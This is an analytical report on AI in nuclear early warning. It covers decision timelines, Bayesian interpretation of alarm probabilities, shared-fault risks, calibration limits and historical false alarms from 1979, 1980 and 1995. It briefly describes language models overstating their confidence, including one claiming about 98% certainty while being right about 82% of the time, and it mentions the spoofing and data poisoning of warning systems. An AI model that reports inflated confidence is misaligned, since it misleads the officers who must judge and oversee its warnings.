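# Autonomous AI and the Decision to Launch on an Uncertain Missile Warning

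## The decision and the warning system behind it

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile launch with satellites and radars in time to respond before the missile lands. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes half that or less. In that time, officers have to work out whether the report is true, and a head of government may have to decide how to respond. Computers have done part of the checking since the 1950s. People now disagree about how much of the checking or the deciding an AI system should do, and how certain its assessment would have to be before anyone let it act.

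In a hypothetical case, an AI system that reads the sensors estimates a 90% probability that missiles are on their way, with ten minutes left before the first one lands. The system could wait for more data, raise the alarm to wake leaders and get bombers off the ground, fire interceptors at the incoming missiles, or retaliate by launching nuclear missiles at the presumed attacker. Nothing like this has happened, and the numbers were chosen for convenience.

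The harm from a mistake differs greatly between these options. Commanders can call a bomber back, but Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

### From the sensor to the president

The United States has published more about its warning system than other nuclear powers have about theirs, so this section uses the American system as its example. Satellites with infrared sensors first detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and computers compare its heat signature with those from earlier launches. Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and England then track the missile itself once it has climbed into view.

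Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command in charge of US nuclear forces, set out how a signal becomes a warning in its Instruction 534-16 of 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a think tank, obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law, and its director went through it in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. STRATCOM splits the work into three roles:

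- Detection is picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion against background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference.
- Discrimination is the analysis that separates events threatening US interests from events that do not, using features such as direction and location.
- Notification is sending the results to the command centres, with the who, what, when and where.

A warning system can correctly detect a launch and still fail at discrimination, which means telling a missile attack from other launches. For example, a satellite makes no error when it detects the plume of a research rocket, but the system can still mistake that rocket for an attacking missile.

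The system can therefore make two kinds of mistake. It can report an attack when there is none (a false alarm), or it can report a real attack too late or not at all (a missed attack). STRATCOM calls the equivalent errors in handling single missile reports "false report" and "mission failure". Operators can reduce one kind of mistake by making the system more or less sensitive, but this increases the other kind. STRATCOM accepts more false reports in regional warning than in warning of an attack on the United States, but it concedes in the instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the same trade-off decades earlier, after a run of false alerts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they wrote that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without swamping the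 system with irrelevant signals, and called striking that balance "a continuing problem".

The main defence against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a launch with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Solar glare may look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described this cross-check as a fundamental feature of the system. But it has gaps. Hays notes that the United States took its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia out of service, which leaves the southern approaches more exposed. Under the 2011 instruction, a sensor system was rated "green" if it covered at least 75% of the threat area, so a system with that rating could miss up to a quarter of the area. Cruise missiles are even harder to detect, and stealthy ones launched from a submarine off the coast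 might escape detection for their whole flight.

People also check the data. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, describes analysts who weigh the sensor reports against the international situation. An apparent mass attack deserves more suspicion in a quiet week than in the middle of a war. Some human safeguards are weaker in a crisis, though. In regional warning, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may drop the second in a crisis.

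A signal that still looks threatening goes to a conference, in effect a scripted, secure telephone call. The Cold War system had three levels. Duty officers at the command posts reviewed the data in a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the forces took first steps to protect themselves. The president joined at the third level, the missile attack conference, which had never been convened when Hart and Goldwater reported. Under a 1977 Pentagon procedure, now in the National Security Archive's collection, a threat assessment conference became a missile attack conference at once if NORAD rated its assessment medium or high. The 2011 instruction uses newer names, the National Event and National Threat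 conferences.

NORAD and STRATCOM teams now report their confidence as "no", "medium" or "high". The AI in the invented case reports 90%, which is a much finer grade. Whether the extra precision means anything depends on how the system arrived at that number.

### How many minutes are left

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of the US launch procedure, reconstructed the response to a Russian land-based missile minute by minute. The table follows his timeline, except for the right-hand column, which is calculated by subtracting each time from his impact time of 27 to 30 minutes.

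| Minutes after launch | Event | Minutes to first impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellite detects the plume | 26–29 |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence | 23–26 |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and any advisers they can reach | 18–26 |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options | 17–21 |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight | 12–20 |
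| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 10–20 |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and authenticates; the Pentagon war room sends the order | 7–13 |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | 5–10 |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | 0–8 |
| 27–30 | First incoming warheads detonate | 0 |

On this schedule, the president is briefed just before the radars detect anything, so the first briefing rests on satellite data, and the radar reports arrive while the president is already deliberating. Chambers and colleagues treat dual phenomenology as a condition for assessing an attack as a viable threat. This is compatible with Blair's sequence if waking the president is a separate step from concluding that the attack is real. Hays suggests that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president.

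The table gives the president seven minutes, but other estimates are lower. Blair writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, and that the president may then have six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. Lewis's interactive timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves "at best 2-3 minutes". These figures are outside experts' reconstructions, and the public evidence probably doesn't support a more precise estimate than two to seven minutes.

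A missile from a submarine would arrive too soon for this schedule. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives it a flight time of 10 to 15 minutes. In his table for the land-based case, about five minutes pass between the president's choice and the first American launch, and about ten before the last missile is out. If those ten minutes are subtracted from a 15-minute flight, the president would have to choose by minute five, before the briefing has begun. A ten-minute flight would leave no time to choose. This calculation is rough, because everyone would hurry and some steps would overlap, but hurrying could not plausibly restore seven minutes for thought. Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts, as Hart and Goldwater warned, so the warning system might not work for long after the first detection.

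### What the deadline applies to

The schedule assumes that the president wants the land-based missiles out of their silos before the incoming warheads arrive. This is called launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The alternative, riding out the attack, means waiting for the warheads to land before deciding whether to retaliate. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for firing before impact, while Hays reserves the term for waiting until the first detonations.

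Analysts disagree about how far the United States relies on launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues write that successive administrations have kept the option without depending on it, and that a president can take as long as he or she needs. Blair argues that practice has differed from policy. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that absorbing the first wave was the official premise but "at the operational level it was never accepted". Blair says exercises still press the president to authorise retaliation quickly. Hays concludes that outsiders cannot tell which plan takes priority because Washington is deliberately ambiguous about it.

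Both positions can be true. No rule forces a president to decide by minute 17, but around then the president loses the use of the silo missiles under attack and any command posts the warheads destroy. Submarines on patrol survive, and their launch would not fit inside the window anyway. The Congressional Research Service (2024), quoting Blair, reports that Minuteman missiles take two minutes to fire after the order reaches them, and submarines take 15. It is less certain that anyone would be left to give the submarines their order. Blair expected the command network to collapse within minutes, or at most hours, of a first strike. If he was right, waiting is risky even for a country whose submarines are safe. Chambers and colleagues are less alarmed about the current system, but they too recommend making forces and communications more survivable, so that a president feels less pressure to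 launch before confirming an attack.

In the invented case, the 90% figure and the ten-minute countdown can reflect quite different states of knowledge, depending on where the missile was launched. If it is a land-based missile, ten minutes before impact is minute 17 to 20 on this timeline, when the president's deliberation is ending. The radars should have been tracking the missile for several minutes by then, so a figure of only 90% would be odd. It might mean that no radar covers that approach or that the radar and satellite data conflict, and either would be worth knowing before acting on the number. If a submarine fired the missile, the launch is at most about five minutes old at that point, and the satellites may be the only source so far. Doubt is natural at that stage, and waiting another minute or two could bring radar data that confirms or contradicts the warning.

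In both versions, less than ten minutes is left for retaliation from the silos. In Blair's 2019 table, the last missile launches ten minutes after the decision. In his 2018 account, as many as 400 missiles launch in under five minutes. So the choice to launch on warning would have to come immediately under the 2019 timing, or by about five minutes into the countdown under the 2018 timing.

### Where a person stands in the chain

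The usual argument for giving a machine more to do is that the deadline is short. US warning systems have long used automation. Hays traces it from the radar-processing computers of the 1950s to satellites that automatically recognised missile plumes by the 1970s, and he reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. These are all uses of automation for detection and discrimination. The AI in the invented case would go further if it could also choose a response.

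With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it. One system could combine several of these arrangements. It might sound an alarm without approval, fire interceptors unless an officer stops it, and be unable to launch a nuclear missile without an order.

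The difference between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop" depends heavily on how much time the person has. Someone with a veto has some control over the outcome if they have half an hour to use it, but may have very little if they have 40 seconds, even though the diagram of the system is identical.

As far as the public record shows, no state lets an AI launch nuclear weapons. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union's work on automatic retaliation. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning system. Its requirements there are less clear, because a person who approves a report may be approving a conclusion that software has already reached.

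Much less is public about other countries. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), a report on a workshop of fifty specialists, describes nine nuclear-armed states whose command systems differ technically and meet no common performance standard. An American timetable is a poor guide to how many minutes a leader in Pakistan or North Korea would have, or to which steps a machine already performs there.

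## What a reported probability of attack means

The 90% in the invented case could be a classifier's score, a calibrated frequency or a degree of belief. These are different quantities. In an example below, a calibrated 90% corresponds to a degree of belief 100,000 times smaller.

### Score, frequency or belief

A classifier is software that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Many classifiers give each category a score between 0 and 1. These scores may not match how often the classifier is right, even though they add up to 1 as probabilities do. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that detects vehicles in images. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1 and had to be corrected towards the middle. If the AI's 90% is a score of this kind, the true probability could be well below 90%.

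A warning system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An attack is under way in 90% of the cases where such a system reports a 90% probability of attack. Testers can check this only by comparing many past reports with what happened.

A degree of belief is how strongly someone should believe that an attack is under way, given everything they know, including how likely an attack was before the signal arrived (the prior probability). *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) uses probability in this sense. A president also needs probability in this sense, because the president has to judge one particular alarm.

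A calibrated AI's reported probability of attack can differ greatly from the probability an officer should assign, because calibration depends on the mix of cases in the test data. Suppose developers calibrate the AI on simulated data in which half the cases are attacks, and its 90% reports are right nine times out of ten. Real attacks are far rarer in peacetime. If the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, an officer who sees the same 90% report should raise that probability to only about nine in a million.

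### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic behind that figure is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1. The rule is:

odds of attack after the signal = odds of attack before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if there is an attack than if there is none. In the simulated data, the odds before any signal were 1 to 1, so a report that raises them to 9 to 1 has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying a prior of one in a million by 9 gives nine in a million.

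This correction assumes that only the proportion of attacks differs between the two settings, and that the signals look the same in both. Real detectors don't meet this assumption exactly. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a program that estimates the probability that an AI system has misbehaved. Across 31 pooled sets of test cases, its probabilities were off by an average of about 5 percentage points. Within a single set, the median error was about 17 points, mainly because the proportion of misbehaviour varied between sets. The program was still good at ranking cases from least to most suspicious, but a standard method for adjusting to a new proportion without labelled examples made its verdicts less accurate.

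Calibration doesn't limit the number of false alarms either. One in ten of a calibrated system's 90% reports is false, whether it issues one such report a decade or one a week. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, gives a toy example in which a checker rejects work only if a calibrated score gives it a 1% chance or less of being correct. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct work rejected, can still exceed 1% because it also depends on how common correct work is.

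### One sensor, then two

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. If the prior probability of attack is one in a million, an alarm raises it to about 990 in a million, or 0.1%.

In a billion such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 0.1% of the occasions without an attack, or about a million times. So there would be about a thousand false alarms for every attack it detected.

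People often get this kind of problem wrong by ignoring how rare the event is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that search a population for a few real targets. Stricter matching quickly reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but the system also starts to miss real targets, so the share of flags that are correct may level off.

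A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. The likelihood ratios then multiply to about 980,000 (990 × 990), so if both sensors raise the alarm, a prior of one in a million becomes a probability of about 50%.

A crisis can have the same effect as a second sensor. If tension has already raised the prior to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm brings the probability to about 50%. NORAD once had a similar rule. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so a positive sign from one type of sensor was enough. Blair saw the danger that tension plus one false alarm would convince NORAD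 of a Soviet attack. With the invented numbers, that combination gives a probability of about 50%, which few people would call high confidence.

In a crisis, NORAD also treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack. An outage is much weaker evidence than an alarm, because equipment fails for ordinary reasons. If a sensor is out of service 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio of an outage is at most 100, even if an attacker would be certain to disable it. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability of attack is then at most about 9%.

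Anyone who receives the AI's 90% therefore has to know whether it already accounts for the crisis. If it does, the president would count the same tension twice by raising the number because relations with the presumed attacker are bad. If it doesn't, the president has to combine it with the prior probability of an attack, which few people can do in their heads in a few minutes.

The prior also has to cover the same period as the false-alarm rate. If each "occasion" lasts ten minutes, a prior of one in a million adds up to about a 5% chance of attack a year. Most people would call that high for peacetime, so the right peacetime figures may be lower than the ones in this example.

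### When the sensors share a fault

The 50% figure for two sensors assumes that their false alarms are independent. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared fault, such as a software error in a computer that handles data from both, sets off both alarms when there is no attack. Two independent false alarms would coincide only once in a million occasions without an attack, so the shared fault is 100 times more likely than coincidence to produce a false double alarm. The likelihood ratio falls from about 980,000 to about 9,700, and the peacetime probability of attack falls from about 50% to about 1%.

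| Sensors reporting an attack | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 (peacetime) | Prior of 1 in 1,000 (crisis) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two, independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two, with a 1 in 10,000 shared fault | 1% | 91% |

Adding a third or fourth sensor would not solve the problem if the same fault could trigger them too. However many alarms went off, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10,000, so the peacetime probability of attack would stay at about 1%.

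The bottom right-hand figure is close to the number in the invented case. Two alarms from sensors with a small shared fault would justify reporting a probability of attack of about 90% in a serious crisis, but about 1% in a quiet week.

Checking a satellite warning against radar, an example of dual phenomenology, reduces the risk of a shared fault, because glare that an infrared satellite mistakes for a missile would not appear on radar. It offers less protection against errors that arise after the data leave the sensors. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two supposedly independent confirmations may not be fully independent unless analysts understand where the uncertainty comes from. If an AI system combines the satellite and radar data, both channels depend on it, and a single error in its analysis could look like agreement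 between two sensors.

More sensors can bring other problems. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that several sensors would all wrongly report an attack at once, unless they shared a failure mode. He worried more about a confusing mixture of true and false data, because conflicting readings were "not an aberration, but the norm" in the warning system. Too much redundancy could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, since it adds conflicting data and complicates processing.

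Bayes' rule can handle some of these conflicts. If one sensor raises the alarm and the other reports nothing when it should be able to detect the attack, the combined likelihood ratio drops to about 10. Even with the crisis prior, the probability of attack is only about 1%. This result holds only if the silent sensor is working and covers the right area, which an attacker would try to prevent.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

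Nobody knows the real values of the numbers in the table. A decade before her paper with Fischbeck, Paté-Cornell studied the reliability of nuclear warning with Neu. Their *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (1985) offered a method for calculating the risk of an accidental nuclear strike and the risk of being unable to respond to a real attack. It covered four launch policies, from launching on warning to launching only after impact.

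Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck examine what to believe when a warning signal arrives. They point out that the evidence behind the probabilities may be thin, which makes them "fuzzy". They separate uncertainty about whether an attack is happening from uncertainty about the probabilities used to work that out. They then ask how to treat the second kind without breaking the rules of probability, and how much it should affect a decision that could start a nuclear war by accident.

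The sensor example shows why the second kind matters. Suppose engineers think the chance of the shared fault is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. If it is 1 in 10,000, two peacetime alarms mean a 1% probability of attack. If it is 1 in a million, they mean about 33%. The overall probability is about 2%, much lower than the 17% average of the two. This is because a fault-prone system produces false double alarms much more often, so a double alarm is itself evidence that the system is fault-prone.

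A decision-maker who has to act at once could use the 2% figure. One who has a few minutes could also use the range from 1% to 33%, because it shows that checking the shared computer could change the answer a lot. The National Academies similarly distinguish uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Even if engineers know a detector's false-alarm rate exactly, they can't predict whether it will raise a false alarm tonight. More intelligence might reduce uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, if there is time to gather it. But more information can also increase uncertainty by revealing a problem nobody had noticed. The Academies warn that pressure to reduce uncertainty "may lead to catastrophic misinformation", which is a reason to be wary of a system that always produces a single number.

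### When an analyst should warn

An analyst can have good reason to issue an alert even when an attack seems unlikely. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to alert a superior now or wait for more signals. At each step, the analyst updates the probabilities, estimates how soon an attack could come, and compares the expected loss from alerting now with that from alerting later. Every alert causes some loss because it disrupts training and other plans. An alert that comes too late for the planned response counts as a missed attack.

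Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrated the model with the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American listening stations had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, which had stopped using their radios. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell instead treated it as weak evidence about where the carriers were. They gave radio silence a probability of 0.8 if the carriers were at home or in the open ocean, 0.5 if they were near a likely target, and 0.2 if they were in areas where the Americans expected heavy radio traffic. As the silence continued, a long voyage to Hawaii became a slightly better explanation.

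Blum and Paté-Cornell initially put the probability that the carriers were heading for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, at 9.5%, against 85.5% for Manila Bay. In their analysis, the best time for an alert about Oahu was still 2 December, when the probability of an attack there within a week was too small to show up on their chart. Even on 6 December it was only 2.5%. The best time was so early because they assumed that a strike on Oahu without warning would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert.

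The result depends on that cost ratio, which they admit no document from 1941 supports. But the reasoning holds for any warning that does little harm compared with the disaster it might prevent. Each response needs its own action threshold. In the invented case, the reasoning could justify waking leaders at a probability far below 90%, but it gives no similar support for launching missiles, because a mistaken launch is also a disaster.

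The model also fits nuclear warning less well because it assumes that an attack will eventually come, so that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption was reasonable in late 1941, when American commanders thought war with Japan was inevitable. But a nuclear alarm may sound when no attack is ever coming, and launching on it would be a worse mistake than acting too early.

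Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as a single source, which is one way to avoid counting a shared fault as two confirmations. This makes the calculations much harder. Their example took about 14,000 probability estimates, though simple rules generated most of them. They also stress that the model can't show that its priors are wrong, and that it produces alerts only for kinds of attack that somebody has already imagined. An AI system that used the same method faster would have both weaknesses.

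### What AI could improve

Making a sensor more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, while better analysis of the same data could reduce both. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes this possibility as one of the main arguments for AI in early warning. Pessimists reply that automated systems have already failed in nuclear warning and elsewhere.

Most of the proposals are for sensor fusion, rejecting false tracks or detecting faults. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) suggests that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. It also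 describes how AI could detect broken equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings.

Of these improvements, fault detection could do more than better sensors to make an alarm believable, provided that the fault detector doesn't fail along with everything else. With the two sensors that have a 1 in 10,000 shared fault, in peacetime, the probability of attack after a double alarm would still be about 1% if AI made each sensor's own false alarms ten times rarer. This is because the shared fault would cause nearly all the false double alarms. If AI instead caught nine out of ten shared faults before they reached the operators, the probability would rise to about 8%.

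### Why calibration is hard for nuclear warning

Engineers can measure parts of the likelihood ratio. Test launches show how well satellites detect missile plumes, and long periods of quiet operation show how often false alarms occur. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so nobody can check how often an attack is actually happening when a system reports a 90% probability of one. Rare faults are also hard to measure, because it would take about 30,000 trials without a shared fault to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in 10,000 per trial.

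Developers would probably fill the gaps with simulations. Hruby and Miller expect this to be needed for newer missiles, which have had few test flights, and for warning-system failures, which are also rare. They caution that synthetic data are no substitute for large amounts of real data. Simulated attacks also reflect what the developers think an attack would look like. The developers choose how many attacks to include, and that choice affects what a calibrated 90% means.

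Unfamiliar conditions can break calibration even in a system that tested well. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse on unfamiliar data even when accuracy partly held up, although larger models tended to do better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models that interpret satellite images. A common fix for poor calibration, temperature scaling, rescales a model's scores using data collected in normal conditions. In one test under cloud, it barely changed the average calibration error, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. A different method of producing the probabilities roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, so developers can reduce the problem, but they have to design for bad conditions in advance.

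*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that a change in the inputs doesn't have to ruin calibration, and offers a training method that adapts a model to new conditions using unlabelled data. The method would be hard to apply here, because even unlabelled data from a real nuclear attack would arrive only once the attack had begun.

Deliberate deception is a further difficulty, because a measured false-alarm rate describes only glare, software bugs and other accidents. Someone trying to fool the system would look for the inputs it handles worst, so the measured rate could be far too low. Hruby and Miller discuss both tampering with training data and feeding misleading signals to a working system, and note that methods for testing AI against such attacks were at an early stage when they wrote.

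A warning system might also use a language model to summarise the evidence and give a probability. These models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on 200 questions and found that two had better probability scores than a human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

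*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap in a harder setting. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked unsolved mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. The selection probably explains part of the gap, because choosing problems by the model's confidence also picks out the ones where it is overconfident. Similarly, an early-warning system that checks the sky continuously and alerts people only when its estimate is high will tend to alert them when the estimate is too high.

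Judgements about an adversary's intent are even harder to calibrate. *From Reliability to Fit* notes that measures such as calibration help least with predictions and assessments of enemy intent, which people may still dispute after the event. An AI system could have an excellent record of recognising missile launches but no meaningful record of recognising nuclear attacks. If it reports a 90% probability of attack that combines the two judgements, its record on launches could make that figure look more reliable than it is.

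### The Pentagon's request for confidence scores

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software that attaches confidence scores to missile warnings. Under its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software should combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It should then produce "confidence-scored alerts" for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The notice covers these threats in general and doesn't propose automating nuclear launch. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects it with missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors.

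Data must be displayed within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two. Displaying data this quickly would leave people more of a ten-minute countdown, but the three seconds between the requirement and the goal matter much less than the minutes a radar can take to confirm a launch.

DIU also asks for transparent reasoning, a record of where the data came from, and documentation of how companies generated their training and test data. These could help officials find shared faults and work out what mix of cases a score is based on. DIU considers the ability to generate or use synthetic data an advantage. Its notice sets numerical targets for speed and data volume but none for calibration, and it doesn't specify whether a confidence score should include the prior probability of attack. An officer who receives a 90% alert could ask whether that figure already accounts for the current crisis,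 but the designers of an automated workflow would have to settle that question before the alert arrived.

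## Past false alarms and how often to expect them

The earlier sensor examples used made-up false-alarm rates. The public data on real rates cover only a few years of the Cold War and consist of counts of the conferences that American officers held to assess warnings.

### Conferences from 1977 to 1983

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses counts of American missile warning conferences from 1977 to 1983. In those seven years there were 999 missile display conferences, the level for duty officers, or about one every two and a half days. The yearly count ranged from 43 to 255. There were also six threat assessment conferences, which brought in senior officers, with either none or two in any year. There is no known American missile attack conference, the level that involves the president.

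These figures exclude routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, such as a change in sensor setup. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 of these routine conferences in 1979, compared with 78 conferences about possible threats.

Sources disagree even on the number of serious alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, lists an alarm on 6 June 1980 as a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater don't list it as one, and a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts it below that level. With only six such conferences in seven years, one disputed case changes the rate noticeably.

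No comparable current data are public. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), Bowsher, then head of the GAO, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms but that false events "have not stopped". Sensors and software have improved since then, but more countries now launch missiles and rockets, so today's rate could be lower or higher.

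### 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software for testing NORAD's computers had simulated an attack, and that the data somehow got into the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

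Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Some of their data also went straight to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers there saw that the sensor data didn't match NORAD's display. The alarm reached a threat assessment conference, and officers ruled it false in less than six minutes.

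Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown gave his account at the time, though he had an interest in reassuring Carter.

Any working sensor could expose this error, and several did. Checking NORAD's processed data for internal consistency might not have exposed it, because a test scenario is meant to look like a real attack. An AI that received only the processed data would likely have reported a high probability of attack, and better pattern recognition could have made it more confident.

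### 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Some time later, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display.

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly transmitted a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

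SAC's bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater say officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't develop as they would in an attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference's checklist included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and that aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

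Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false data came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was likely but not certain. Bowsher put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

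As in 1979, the direct sensor data showed that the alarm was false. Software could also have rejected the 1980 data fairly easily, because the numbers were erratic. Hart and Goldwater worried more about the opposite mistake, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come first.

One of these two alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the night reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980, and the hour of the call fits the June alarm.

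### 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russia's warning system registered it as a possible Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. Russia's leaders decided not to launch, and radar tracking showed that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other alarm that reached the equivalent of a missile attack conference, in which a national leader explicitly considers an immediate nuclear response. They rate the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 one level lower.

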